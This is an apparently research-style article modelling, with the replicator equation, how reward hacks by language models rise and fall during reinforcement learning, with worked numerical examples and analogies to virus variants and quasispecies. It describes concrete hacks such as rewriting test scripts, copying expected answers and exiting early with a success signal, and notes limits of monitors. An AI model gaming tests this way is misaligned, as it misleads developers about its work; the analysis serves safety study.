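# The rise and fall of intermediate reward hacks in replicator models of reinforcement learning

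## Competing behaviors and the replicator equation

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it to teach language models to write code, solve mathematics problems and carry out long tasks. The scoring rule rarely measures exactly what the developers want, so a model can learn to score well without doing the work. Often several such shortcuts exist and some score higher than others, so a higher-scoring one may later replace a shortcut that spread early in training. The replicator equation, from evolutionary theory, describes this succession. It treats a model's possible behaviors as types in a population and gives how fast each becomes more or less common.

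### Rewards and reward hacks

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and generates another, the completion. The policy is the probability distribution over the completions the model can generate for a given prompt. The reward is the number the scoring rule assigns to a completion. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes the goal of training as maximizing the expected reward, the average reward over prompts and the completions the policy generates for them. A rollout is one complete response sampled during training. In *F-GRPO* (2026), for instance, the algorithm samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and rewards each according to whether its final answer is correct.

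For programming tasks, the scoring rule is usually a suite of tests that runs the submitted code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A model can tamper with these tests if they are in a folder where it can edit files. *Soft-SVeRL* describes rewards from automatic checkers as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the policy, which is true of a program that compares two numbers but not of an editable test suite. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, lists the known ways around such tests: changing or deleting them, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, and exiting early with a signal of success. These are reward hacks, or exploits, meaning behaviors that earn reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Gui points out that training reinforces them just as it would reinforce a real solution.

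Suppose a model must write a function that computes delivery routes, and its working folder holds a test script and a file of example cases with their correct answers. The script also runs a few cases that the model cannot see. An honest solution computes the routes, though on a hard problem it often gets some of them wrong. A mild hack copies the answers from the file and returns them for the matching inputs, so it passes every visible case and fails the hidden ones. A severe hack rewrites the test script to report success whatever the code does. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) monitors coding agents for both kinds of hack, special-cased answers and edits to the test files. If honest attempts pass few enough cases, the mild hack earns more reward than honest work but less than the severe hack. This makes it an intermediate exploit, meaning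 one that earns more than the initially common behavior but less than some other available behavior.

Severity and reward rise together in this example, but they are separate quantities, and selection during training acts only on reward. Severity is how harmful a hack is. Gui ranks hacks by how far the agent's access departs from what an engineer could legitimately reach, regardless of the score. If the developers made the test script read-only, an attempt to rewrite it would be just as severe but would earn nothing. Honest work can also earn as much as a hack. In the training environments of *SimHack* (2026), code receives 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the full test suite or a weaker check that the environment leaves exposed, so a correct program and a successful hack both earn 3.5.

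### From outputs to shares

A model can write the same honest solution in thousands of ways, with different variable names or comments, so tracking each text separately is impractical. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) argues that the texts a model can generate for one prompt typically fall into a small number of modes, such as recurring solution paths or templates. The probability of a mode is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts in it. Here, a behavior is a class of outputs that use the same strategy, and its share w_i is the fraction of sampled outputs that show behavior i at a given moment in training.

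The shares sum to one only if every output belongs to exactly one behavior, so ambiguous cases need a rule. *SimHack* labels each sample as a hack, correct or other, and puts a half-right program that happens to fit the example cases in "other". An agent may also edit the test files and still submit correct code. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* counts such an episode as hacking because the agent edited the tests, regardless of the outcome. A researcher could reasonably count it as correct instead, which would change the measured shares.

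Each behavior also has a reward r_i, the average over the outputs that belong to it. The average reward of the whole model is the weighted sum

r̄ = Σ_i w_i r_i.

In the simplest version of the model, the r_i are constant. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) makes the underlying assumption explicit by treating the language model as a mixture of fixed policies, where training changes only the weights. The r_i are not constant if, for example, the model's honest solutions improve with practice, or if the reward for one output depends on the others sampled with it, as with the bonuses for diverse answers analyzed in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

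### The replicator equation

With shares and rewards defined, the replicator equation is

dw_i/dt = w_i (r_i − r̄).

The left side is how fast behavior i's share of outputs changes. The share's proportional growth rate equals the behavior's reward minus the current average reward. A behavior that earns 0.2 more than average therefore grows at a rate of 20% per unit of time, which is 2 percentage points if it accounts for 10% of outputs and 0.2 points if it accounts for 1%. Time measures accumulated training, and the number of training steps in one unit depends on the learning rate.

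Under the replicator equation, the changes in all the shares add up to r̄ − r̄ = 0, so the shares continue to sum to one. Adding the same amount to every reward does not affect how the shares evolve, because only differences from the average matter. The equation has no counterpart to mutation, so a behavior with a share of exactly zero stays at zero, and a hack that the model never samples cannot spread, however much reward it would earn.

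Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation in 1978 in evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in populations whose members interact. There, w_i is the fraction of a population that plays strategy i, and fitness takes the place of reward. Fitness usually depends on what the rest of the population does. Aggression, for example, is more successful when most others are timid than when most are aggressive. Constant rewards are the special case without such interaction. The step from populations to a single learner is also old. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it the population-policy equivalence, under which the probabilities that one agent gives to its actions play the part of population fractions.

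### Derivation from natural gradient ascent

An analogy with evolution does not show that training follows the equation. For one idealized training rule, however, the equation follows exactly, and Barzdukas and colleagues give the argument in a remark to their main proof. It starts from the softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Give each behavior a score η_i, which can be any real number, and set

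w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j).

Raising one score raises that behavior's share at the expense of all the others. To be exact, a small increase in η_i changes share w_j at the rate w_j(δ_ij − w_i), where δ_ij is 1 when i and j are the same behavior and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the rewards and adding up gives the effect on the average reward:

∂r̄/∂η_i = Σ_j r_j w_j (δ_ij − w_i) = w_i (r_i − r̄).

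This is the gradient, the direction in the space of scores along which r̄ rises fastest. Equal changes in score, however, can have very different effects on what the model does. Adding 1 to a behavior's score has a large effect if the behavior has a share of one half, but hardly any if its share is one in a million. Natural gradient ascent corrects for this by measuring the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, whose entries are F_ij = w_i(δ_ij − w_j).

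The inverse turns out to be easy to apply. Multiplying F by the list of rewards gives, for behavior i,

Σ_j w_i (δ_ij − w_j) r_j = w_i (r_i − r̄),

which is the gradient again. So the gradient equals F times the rewards, and undoing F leaves the rewards themselves:

dη_i/dt = r_i.

(Strictly, F has no inverse, because adding one constant to every score leaves all the shares unchanged. For the same reason the missing constant does no harm.) Under natural gradient ascent, then, each score climbs at a steady speed equal to the behavior's reward. The softmax converts these speeds into changes of share:

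dw_i/dt = Σ_j w_i (δ_ij − w_j) r_j = w_i (r_i − r̄).

That is the replicator equation. If rewards are fixed, each share after time t is proportional to its starting value multiplied by e^(r_i t).

Rad and colleagues derive the same equation from discrete steps. At each step, they choose the new shares that maximize expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current shares. The solution is to multiply each share by an exponential of its reward, then rescale the shares to sum to one. As the steps get smaller, this update approaches the replicator equation.

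Ordinary gradient ascent omits the correction. The scores then follow dη_i/dt = w_i(r_i − r̄), and the shares obey a different though related equation, which Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, set beside the replicator equation:

dw_i/dt = w_i [ w_i (r_i − r̄) − Σ_j w_j² (r_j − r̄) ].

The extra factor w_i inside the bracket makes rare behaviors grow slowly. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the best rewarded behaviors still take over eventually, so the two rules lead to the same final behaviors along different trajectories. We call the rule with the extra factor plain softmax policy gradient.

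### GRPO and the KL penalty

Most of the experiments that bear on the model use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, rather than either rule in its pure form. For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of outputs, scores them, subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes outputs with a positive result more likely and outputs with a negative result less likely. If two outputs in a group of eight earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two successes get about +1.7 each and the failures about −0.6. The group average serves as a baseline, for which older methods had to train a second model. Gao and colleagues explain that subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction, provided each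 reward depends only on its own output.

GRPO resembles the replicator equation in that both compare a reward with a current average. But GRPO applies the comparison through an ordinary gradient step and rescales it by the spread of rewards in each group, so the replicator equation is an idealization of GRPO.

Many training runs add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its reference probability. It limits how far training can shift the shares. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as tilting the reference model toward high-reward responses, whereas training without it can collapse onto a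 narrow set of outputs that exploit errors in the reward. *DeepSeekMath* used a penalty coefficient of 0.04, while *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) set it to zero, as some recent training recipes do. The discrete derivation by Rad and colleagues also includes a KL penalty, but measures the divergence from the current policy at each step. This slows change without keeping the model near its starting point, so the replicator equation describes training without the usual KL penalty.

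### Two behaviors

With only two behaviors the equation has a familiar solution. Let w be the share of a hack, 1 − w the share of honest work, and Δ the amount by which the hack's reward exceeds the honest one. The average reward lies wΔ above the honest reward, so the hack's advantage over the average is (1 − w)Δ, and

dw/dt = Δ w (1 − w).

This is the logistic equation, whose solution is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while the hack is rare, fastest when it makes up half of the outputs, and slow again when little honest work remains to displace. The curve becomes a straight line in terms of the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares:

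ln( w / (1 − w) ) = ln( w₀ / (1 − w₀) ) + Δt,

where w₀ is the starting share. Take a hack that begins at 1% of outputs with a reward advantage of 0.5. Its log-odds start at about −4.6 and rise by 0.5 per unit of time, so it reaches half of all outputs at about time 9.2 and 99% at about 18.4. Had it begun at 0.1%, it would have reached one half at about 13.8. A tenfold rarer start delays the takeover by a fixed amount and does not prevent it. On an ordinary plot of hacking rates the early part of the curve looks flat, although the log-odds are already climbing at full speed.

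### Why the average reward never falls

However many behaviors there are, fixed rewards guarantee that the average reward never declines under the replicator equation. The proof takes two lines:

dr̄/dt = Σ_i r_i dw_i/dt = Σ_i w_i r_i (r_i − r̄)

= Σ_i w_i (r_i − r̄)² ≥ 0.

The second line holds because Σ_i w_i (r_i − r̄) is zero, so subtracting r̄ from the factor r_i leaves the sum unchanged. The final sum is the variance of reward across behaviors. Average reward therefore rises quickly when common behaviors earn very different rewards, and stops rising only when every behavior still present earns the same reward. This identity is a form of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection.

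The reward in this proof is the measured reward, which includes reward earned by hacks. In the coding example, r̄ rises when the model moves from honest solutions to copied answers, and rises again when it moves to rewriting the test script, so a steadily rising reward curve is not evidence that the code is getting better.

A behavior's share grows while the average reward r̄ is below that behavior's reward and shrinks once r̄ is above it. Since r̄ never decreases, a share that starts to shrink never recovers. With only two behaviors, r̄ always lies between their rewards, so neither share can switch from growing to shrinking. At fixed rewards, an exploit can therefore rise and then fall only if there are at least two other behaviors, one that earns less and one that earns more.

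## A worked example with honest work, a mild hack and a severe hack

If rewards are fixed, a pocket calculator is enough to track three competing behaviors from start to finish. This example uses the route-planning task again, where the mild hack is copying answers and the severe hack is rewriting the test script. At the start, about one output in a hundred is a mild hack, one in a million is a severe hack, and the rest are honest.

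### The exact solution

Under fixed rewards, as the natural gradient derivation showed, each share is proportional to its starting value times e^(r_i t). Dividing by the total gives the exact solution:

w_i(t) = w_i(0) e^(r_i t) / Σ_j w_j(0) e^(r_j t).

Each numerator depends only on one behavior's own reward and starting share, so we can let every behavior grow exponentially as if it had no rivals and rescale at the end. Working with the numerators alone removes the term containing the average. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (Krug, 2018) sets the general solution as an exercise, with the hint to look for a transformation that removes this term.

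The same formula appears in recent work on language models. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives it for training on problems with checkable answers. The behaviors in that paper are solution strategies that a model uses across many problems, and a strategy's reward is its average success rate over those problems. The formula also holds in discrete time. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, obtain it for mirror descent, a family of stepwise updates that includes the one in Rad and colleagues' discrete derivation. After t exact steps of size η, the model's probabilities are those of the base model multiplied by e^(tηr) and rescaled.

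### One peak each, in order of reward

With fixed rewards, the average reward r̄ never falls, so it passes each behavior's reward at most once. Each behavior's share therefore peaks at most once, when r̄ equals that behavior's reward, and behaviors with lower rewards peak earlier. The share of a behavior that earns less than the starting average shrinks from the beginning, and the share of the best rewarded behavior never peaks.

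A plot of the logarithms of the shares shows this. The slope of each curve is r_i − r̄, which decreases at a rate equal to the variance of reward. This rate is the same for every behavior, so all the curves bend downward equally at any given time. They differ only in their starting heights and initial slopes.

The argument holds only if rewards stay fixed during training. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) splits the change in a population's average fitness into two parts, one from changes in each type's share of the population and one from changes in the fitness of the types. The first part equals the variance in fitness, so it cannot be negative, but the second can have either sign. If rewards change during training, the average can fall, and a behavior that has already peaked can grow again.

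### The main example

Let honest work earn an average reward of 0.3, the mild hack 0.6 and the severe hack 1.0. Their starting shares are about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.000001, so the average reward across all three is 0.303. Honest work earns slightly less than this, so its share falls from the start.

The mild hack begins with one output for every 99 honest ones, and this ratio grows at a rate of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The two shares are equal when e^(0.3t) = 99, or t = ln(99)/0.3 ≈ 15.3.

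The mild hack's share peaks when the average reward equals its own reward, 0.6. An honest output earns 0.3 less than that and a severe hack earns 0.4 more, so the average is 0.6 when the severe hack's share is three quarters of the honest share. The ratio of severe hacks to honest outputs starts at 1 to 990,000 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.7, so it reaches three quarters at t = ln(0.75 × 990,000)/0.7, or about 19.3. There are then 3.31 mild hacks and 0.75 severe hacks for every honest output, so the mild hack's share is 3.31/(1 + 3.31 + 0.75), or about 65%.

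The severe hack starts 10,000 times rarer than the mild hack, but the ratio of severe to mild grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The severe hack overtakes the mild hack at t = ln(10,000)/0.4, or about 23.0.

| Time | Honest work | Mild hack | Severe hack | All hacking | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0.09% | 16.9% | 0.35 |
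| 15.3 (mild hack overtakes honest work) | 48.9% | 48.9% | 2.2% | 51.1% | 0.46 |
| 19.3 (mild hack peaks) | 19.7% | 65.4% | 14.8% | 80.3% | 0.60 |
| 23.0 (severe hack overtakes mild hack) | 4.7% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 95.3% | 0.78 |
| 25 | 1.7% | 30.7% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 5.8% | 94.1% | 99.9% | 0.98 |

When the mild hack peaks, the severe hack already accounts for about 15% of outputs. Between that peak and t = 25, the mild hack loses about 35 percentage points and honest work loses 18, and the severe hack gains all of them. A developer who tracked only the mild hack would see it fall by more than half, from 65% to 31%, while total hacking rose from 80% to 98%.

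After its peak, the mild hack stays above its starting share of 1% until about t = 34.5, when nearly all the other outputs are severe hacks. Liu's general rule is that a strategy ends up below its starting share when its reward is less than (1/t) ln Σ_j w_j(0) e^(r_j t). This expression is the average of r̄ from time 0 to t, whereas whether a share is growing at time t depends on the current value of r̄.

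Entropy, which measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the behaviors, also rises and falls. It goes from 0.06 at the start to 0.88 at the mild hack's peak, then falls to 0.23 at t = 30. Liu proves that entropy rises before it collapses exactly when reward and the logarithm of the starting share are negatively correlated across the initial outputs. This holds in the example because the better rewarded behaviors start out rarer.

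In the calculation, the severe hack's share grows smoothly from one in a million. A real training run samples a limited number of outputs at each step, and until about t = 10 fewer than one output in a thousand is a severe hack. The run might therefore sample no severe hacks for a while, which would delay their rise. If the severe hack's share were exactly zero, the mild hack's share would keep rising toward 100%.

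### The same pattern in virus variants

Variants of the virus that causes COVID-19 have replaced one another in much this way. *The Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Variant Omicron* compares the variants in the United Kingdom and Denmark, where Alpha displaced the earlier strains almost completely, Delta then displaced Alpha, and Omicron became dominant in December 2021. In the British data, the ratio of Alpha to the earlier strains grew about 2.7-fold per week, the ratio of Delta to Alpha 3.2-fold, and the ratio of Omicron to Delta 8.1-fold. The closed-form solution also predicts exponential growth in the ratio of two types.

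In *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024) tested how well such a formula predicts future shares. One of their models gives each variant a fixed growth advantage, just as the replicator equation with constant rewards gives each behavior a fixed reward. They fitted it to the data available on successive dates in 2022 and compared its forecasts with the shares that later data showed. In the United States and the United Kingdom, its median error 30 days ahead was 0.7 percentage points. A naive forecast that carried the latest observed shares forward had median errors of 2.0 and 3.6 points, respectively.

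The mean errors of the fixed-advantage model were much larger, about 6 points in both countries, because a minority of forecasts were far off. Abousamra and colleagues found that estimates of a variant's advantage changed sharply in its first one to three weeks, when few of its sequences were available. The growth rate of a highly rewarded hack would likewise be hardest to estimate while the hack is rare.

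The virus data show that a simple model with fixed advantages can describe the rise and fall of an intermediate type, but they are not evidence that language models behave this way in training. The variants arose by mutation at different times, whereas the replicator equation requires every type to be present from the start. A variant's advantage can also change as people acquire immunity.

### When the mild hack takes the lead

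If the severe hack instead starts at 0.001, with the same rewards and the mild hack still at 0.01, it overtakes the mild hack at about t = 5.8, while honest work still accounts for most outputs. The mild hack peaks at about t = 9.4 with only 9% of outputs, against 52% for honest work and 39% for the severe hack. It overtakes honest work at t = 15.3, as before, but by then each has only about 2%. The most common behavior therefore changes directly from honest work to the severe hack of rewriting the tests.

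The two runs differ in the order of two crossings. Write h, m and s for honest work, the mild hack and the severe hack, and suppose that they start in that order, from most to least common. The mild hack becomes the most common behavior at some point if and only if it overtakes honest work before the severe hack overtakes it:

ln( w_h(0) / w_m(0) ) / (r_m − r_h) < ln( w_m(0) / w_s(0) ) / (r_s − r_m).

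This inequality holds in the main example (15.3 < 23.0) but fails with the more common severe hack (15.3 > 5.8).

With the example's rewards, if the mild hack starts at 1% of outputs, it takes the lead only if the severe hack starts below about 0.002%, or one in 46,000. Exactly at this threshold, all three shares equal one third at t = 15.3. Raising the severe hack's reward has a similar effect to raising its starting share. If the severe hack starts at one in a million, as in the main example, its reward would have to exceed about 1.2 to keep the mild hack from leading.

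The mild hack's starting share affects how high it rises but hardly affects when it peaks. It peaks when the severe hack's share reaches three quarters of the honest share, and the mild hack's share affects neither that threshold nor how fast the ratio of severe to honest grows. If the mild hack started at 0.1% instead of 1%, with honest work making up the difference, it would still peak at about t = 19.3, but at 16% instead of 65%, and it would never have the largest share.

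On a logarithmic scale, each numerator in the solution is a straight line, and the most common behavior at any moment is the one with the highest line. *Breaking records in the evolutionary race* uses this picture for evolving populations with any number of types. The most common type changes at the corners of the upper envelope of the lines.

### How the mild hack delays the severe hack

The mild hack slows the growth of the severe hack's share without changing its odds against honest work. Dividing one closed-form solution by the other cancels the common denominator:

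ln( w_s / w_h ) = ln( w_s(0) / w_h(0) ) + (r_s − r_h) t.

In the main example, these log-odds start at −13.8 and rise by 0.7 per unit of time. The formula does not include the mild hack's reward or share. By the same argument, as Barzdukas and colleagues note, the ratio between the shares of two behaviors with equal rewards stays constant, however much both shares grow or shrink.

The severe hack's share of all outputs grows at the rate r_s − r̄, its own reward minus the average reward. The spread of the mild hack raises the average and so slows this growth. At t = 15.3 the average reward is 0.46. Without the mild hack, and with the same starting ratio of severe hacks to honest work, it would be 0.33. The severe hack's share therefore grows at a rate of 0.54 instead of 0.67.

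Evolutionary biologists call this kind of competition clonal interference. In a large asexual population, a second beneficial mutation often appears before the first has taken over. Krug explains that the second mutation raises the population's average fitness and so reduces the advantage of the first. His example is Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which began in 1988 with 12 genetically identical populations. Genetic analysis of the first 60,000 generations showed extensive clonal interference.

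In the closed-form solution, the severe hack's share at every moment equals the share it would have without the mild hack, multiplied by 1 − w_m, where w_m is the mild hack's share. At t = 19.3, the severe hack would have 43% of outputs if the mild hack did not exist. Because the mild hack has 65% of outputs, the severe hack has 35% of that 43%, or about 15%.

The reduction is greatest at the mild hack's peak and then fades. After the peak, the mild hack earns less than the average, so it lowers r̄ and the severe hack's share grows faster than it would without the mild hack. The severe hack reaches half of all outputs at about t = 23.2, compared with 19.7 without the mild hack. A developer who blocked the mild hack from the start would therefore see larger shares of both the severe hack and honest work at any given time, with the ratio between them unchanged.

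The ratio stays the same because the rewards do not change with the mix of behaviors. *On the asymptotic behavior of the solutions to the replicator equation* (Karev, Novozhilov and Berezovskaya, 2009) gives explicit solutions for a wider class of models, where fitness can depend on the whole population. In one example, a type's fitness is its own fixed value multiplied by the population's average value. The ratio of two types' shares still changes exponentially with the difference between their fixed values, but the speed of that change is proportional to the average value. A third type that raised the average would therefore make the ratio between the other two change faster.

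### Swapping the labels

The calculation does not depend on the best rewarded behavior being a hack. Suppose instead that the model starts out trying to rewrite the test script in 99% of its outputs, perhaps because this worked in earlier training. The developers have since protected the script in most tasks, so these attempts now earn only 0.3 on average. Copying answers from the example file still earns 0.6. A correct program passes every case and earns 1.0, but at first only one output in a million is a correct program.

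The rewards and starting shares are the same as in the main example, with the labels "honest work" and "severe hack" exchanged. The mild hack's share and the average reward therefore follow the same curves as before. The mild hack overtakes the initially common behavior at t = 15.3, peaks at 65% at t = 19.3 and drops to 31% by t = 25. But now honest work displaces it. At t = 25 hacking accounts for about 32% of outputs and is declining, while in the main example it accounted for 98% and was still rising. Because the mild hack's fall is identical in the two cases, an observer can't tell from it alone whether hacking as a whole is declining.

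Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related result about training with automatic checkers. They study a checker that either accepts or rejects each answer, and that accepts every correct answer but may also accept wrong ones. The training record contains the prompts, the answers, the checker's verdicts and the model's internal quantities at every step. This record has the same distribution whichever of the accepted answers are correct, so a monitor that uses only the record cannot tell whether any of them are hacks. An adjustment to training that uses only the record also cannot guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers, because the record would be the same if the hacks were the correct answers and the correct answers were the hacks.

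Their setting is narrower than the example here, since every accepted answer earns the same reward. It also excludes a monitor that knows from outside the record what a hack looks like, such as a developer who can recognize a rewritten test script. Moya and colleagues supply this information with audits, which reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct. In the worked example, even a small audit would distinguish the original case from the one with the labels swapped. If a developer checked 20 random outputs at t = 25, most likely none would be honest in the original case, and about 14 would be honest in the swapped one.

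## Many competing behaviors and which of them become common

A model can usually exploit its tests in more than two ways. The exact solution for fixed rewards covers any number of behaviors, and it shows that a hack can earn more than every behavior that started out more common and still never become the most common one.

### The highest line leads

On a logarithmic scale, each behavior's numerator in the exact solution is the straight line

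ln w_i(0) + r_i t.

Each behavior's line starts at the logarithm of the behavior's starting share, and its slope is the behavior's reward. The highest line belongs to the most common behavior, and the vertical gap between two lines is the log-odds between their behaviors. A different behavior becomes the most common at each corner of the upper envelope, the top edge of the set of lines.

A line can overtake the leader only if it is steeper and started lower, so each new leader earns more reward than the previous one and started out rarer. We can find the whole sequence by starting with the behavior that is most common at first and calculating when each better rewarded behavior would overtake it. The one that overtakes first is the next leader, and we repeat this from each new leader until no better rewarded behavior is left.

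### An example with five behaviors

Let behaviors A, B, C, D and E earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. A starts with about 99% of outputs, B with one in a hundred, C with one in ten thousand, D with one in a million and E with one in a trillion. The rarer a behavior is at the start, the more it earns.

B would overtake A at t = ln(99)/0.2, or about 23.0. By the same calculation, D would overtake A at 27.6, C at 30.7 and E at 34.5, so B takes the lead from A. D would overtake B at 30.7, E at 38.4 and C at 46.1, so D leads next. Only E earns more reward than D, and it overtakes D at 46.1.

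| Time | A (0.2) | B (0.4) | C (0.5) | D (0.7) | E (1.0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 10⁻¹⁰% | 0.20 |
| 23.0 (B overtakes A) | 45.5% | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.004% | 0.33 |
| 26.5 (B peaks) | 25.7% | 52.1% | 7.4% | 14.8% | 0.04% | 0.40 |
| 30.7 (D overtakes B) | 8.7% | 41.0% | 8.8% | 41.0% | 0.4% | 0.52 |
| 38.9 (D peaks) | 0.3% | 6.8% | 3.3% | 80.1% | 9.5% | 0.70 |
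| 46.1 (E overtakes D) | 0.005% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.85 |
| 60 | <0.001% | <0.001% | <0.001% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 1.00 |

C never leads. Its share peaks at about 9% at t = 30.1, when the average reward passes 0.5. C eventually overtakes B, which earns less, but by then each makes up only half a percent of outputs.

C comes closest to the lead when D overtakes B. At that moment B and D each have 41% of outputs, about 4.6 times as much as C. If C had started 4.6 times more common, at just under 0.05%, it would have tied with them, and with any higher start it would have led for a while. A reward above 0.55 would also have given it a temporary lead. A plot can show which behaviors ever lead, without the need to calculate when each one overtakes another. Each behavior is a point, with its reward on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its starting share on the vertical axis. A string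 stretched over the top of the points from A to E touches the behaviors that lead at some time (A, B, D and E) and passes above C.

A behavior that leads for longer reaches a higher peak share. B leads for about 8 units of time and peaks at 52%, while D leads for about 15 and peaks at 80%.

Whether C leads also depends on which other behaviors are available. If the developers blocked B from the start, D would overtake A directly at t = 27.6, before C could. If they blocked D instead, E would overtake B before C could. But if they blocked both B and D, C would lead from t = 30.7 to 36.8. A hack that stays below 10% in one training run can therefore become the most common behavior in the next, with no change in its own reward, because the developers have blocked its competitors.

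### Reward order and severity order

The solution depends on each behavior's reward and starting share, but not on its severity. Successive leading hacks become steadily more severe only if, among the hacks that lead, the more severe ones earn more and start out rarer. If a severe hack earned more than a mild one and also started out more common, its share would always be larger and the mild hack would never lead.

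The same five lines can describe opposite sequences. Suppose that A is honest work on the route-planning task and the model has four hacks available. Ranked from least to most severe by Gui's criterion of how far the agent exceeds legitimate access, they are: submitting a rough approximation that stays within the error the tests allow, copying answers from the example file, exiting early with a success signal, and rewriting the test script.

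| Behavior | Reward | Starting share | Severity rises | Severity falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 99% | honest work | honest work |
| B | 0.4 | 1% | rough approximation | rewriting the test script |
| C (never leads) | 0.5 | 0.01% | copying answers | exiting early |
| D | 0.7 | 0.0001% | exiting early | copying answers |
| E | 1.0 | 10⁻¹⁰% | rewriting the test script | rough approximation |

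Severity could rise if the tests allow very little error, so that approximations often fail, and the script can be edited. It could fall if the script is read-only in most tasks, so that attempts to rewrite it earn only 0.4 on average, and the tests accept almost any approximation. In the second case, honest work gives way to rewriting the script, then to copying answers and finally to rough approximations. The total share of hacking follows the same curve in both cases and is above 99% by t = 40.

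To track average severity, give each behavior a severity score z_i and let z̄ be the average over all outputs. Under the replicator equation,

dz̄/dt = Σ_i w_i z_i (r_i − r̄).

The right side is the covariance of severity and reward across current outputs. Average severity therefore rises when more severe outputs tend to earn more reward, and falls when they tend to earn less. Severity is scored from 0 for honest work to 4 for rewriting the script. In the rising case, the average ends near 4. In the falling case, it first climbs to about 2.8 at t = 29.5, as rewriting the script displaces honest work, and then declines to about 1.

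Either order is plausible in practice. A hack that takes over the scoring can earn full reward on any problem, however hard, so more severe hacks can earn more. But developers have the most reason to guard against severe hacks, and a guard that works most of the time lowers their average reward.

### How many leaders to expect

If the rewards and starting shares of a thousand behaviors were drawn at random, how many would ever become the most common? Statistical physicists have studied this question in the quasispecies model, which describes very large populations of self-replicating molecules or microbes. Each type in the model is a genetic sequence that multiplies at a rate set by its fitness, and copying errors occasionally turn it into a different sequence.

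Suppose the population starts with a single sequence. After one generation, copying errors have produced a tiny number of copies of every other sequence. Each position at which a sequence differs from the original multiplies its number of copies by the error probability. Krug and Karl, in *Punctuated evolution for the quasispecies model*, simplified the model by ignoring all later errors. Each sequence then grows exponentially at its own rate, so the logarithm of its number of copies follows a straight line, as in the closed-form solution for training. They compared simulations of the simplified and full models under strong selection, for sequences of 8 and 10 positions. The two models had indistinguishable distributions for the number of lead changes and the time of the last one.

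In the simplest version, each of N types starts out rarer than the one before by the same factor, and their fitnesses are independent draws from the same distribution. A type can lead only if it sets a record, meaning it is fitter than every type that started out more common. The k-th type is equally likely to rank anywhere among the first k in fitness, so it sets a record with probability 1/k. The expected number of records is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which grows like ln N. The expected number of leaders is no larger than this, because some record holders, such as C in the example, never lead.

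Krug and Karl conjectured from simulations that the average number of lead changes grows as β ln N, with β below 1. Sire, Majumdar and Dean later solved the model in *Exact solution of a model of time-dependent evolutionary dynamics* and confirmed the conjectured values of β, which are 1/2 when very high fitness values are exponentially rare and 2/3 when fitness is spread evenly between fixed limits. The second case may be closer to training, where a test suite usually has a maximum score. With β at 2/3, ten times as many behaviors would add only about 1.5 lead changes on average.

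In the version with full genetic sequences, many sequences are equally rare at the start, and only the fittest of each such group can lead. For sequences of L positions with two possible letters each, Jain (2007, *Evolutionary dynamics of the most populated genotype on rugged fitness landscapes*) calculated an average of √(πL)/2 lead changes when the logarithm of fitness follows an exponential distribution. With 100 positions, there are about 10³⁰ sequences but only about 9 lead changes. A formula from Jain and Krug (*Evolutionary trajectories in rugged fitness landscapes*) gives about 31 record holders for the same length, so most record holders never lead. Jain and Krug also found that when a few sequences are far fitter than the rest, the number of lead changes falls toward one, because the best sequence takes over directly and no intermediate one leads.

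The last lead change can come very late. One line overtakes another at a time equal to the difference in their starting heights divided by the difference in their slopes, and the slopes of the two best types can be almost equal. Krug and Karl showed that the probability of a last change at time T falls only as 1/T² for large T, whatever the fitness distribution. The average time is therefore infinite, as Jain and Krug point out. If training follows the same equations, a hack that dominates for a long time may still not have the highest reward.

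These counts assume that fitness is unrelated to starting rarity, which is not guaranteed for hacks. If rewards rose with rarity in the right way, every behavior could lead in turn. All five behaviors in the example would have led if C had started at 0.1%. Real training runs also end after a limited number of steps, and if the example had stopped at t = 40, E would not yet have led. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect only a small share of the available hacks to lead, but it does not predict how many will lead in a particular model.

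### Competing lineages of yeast

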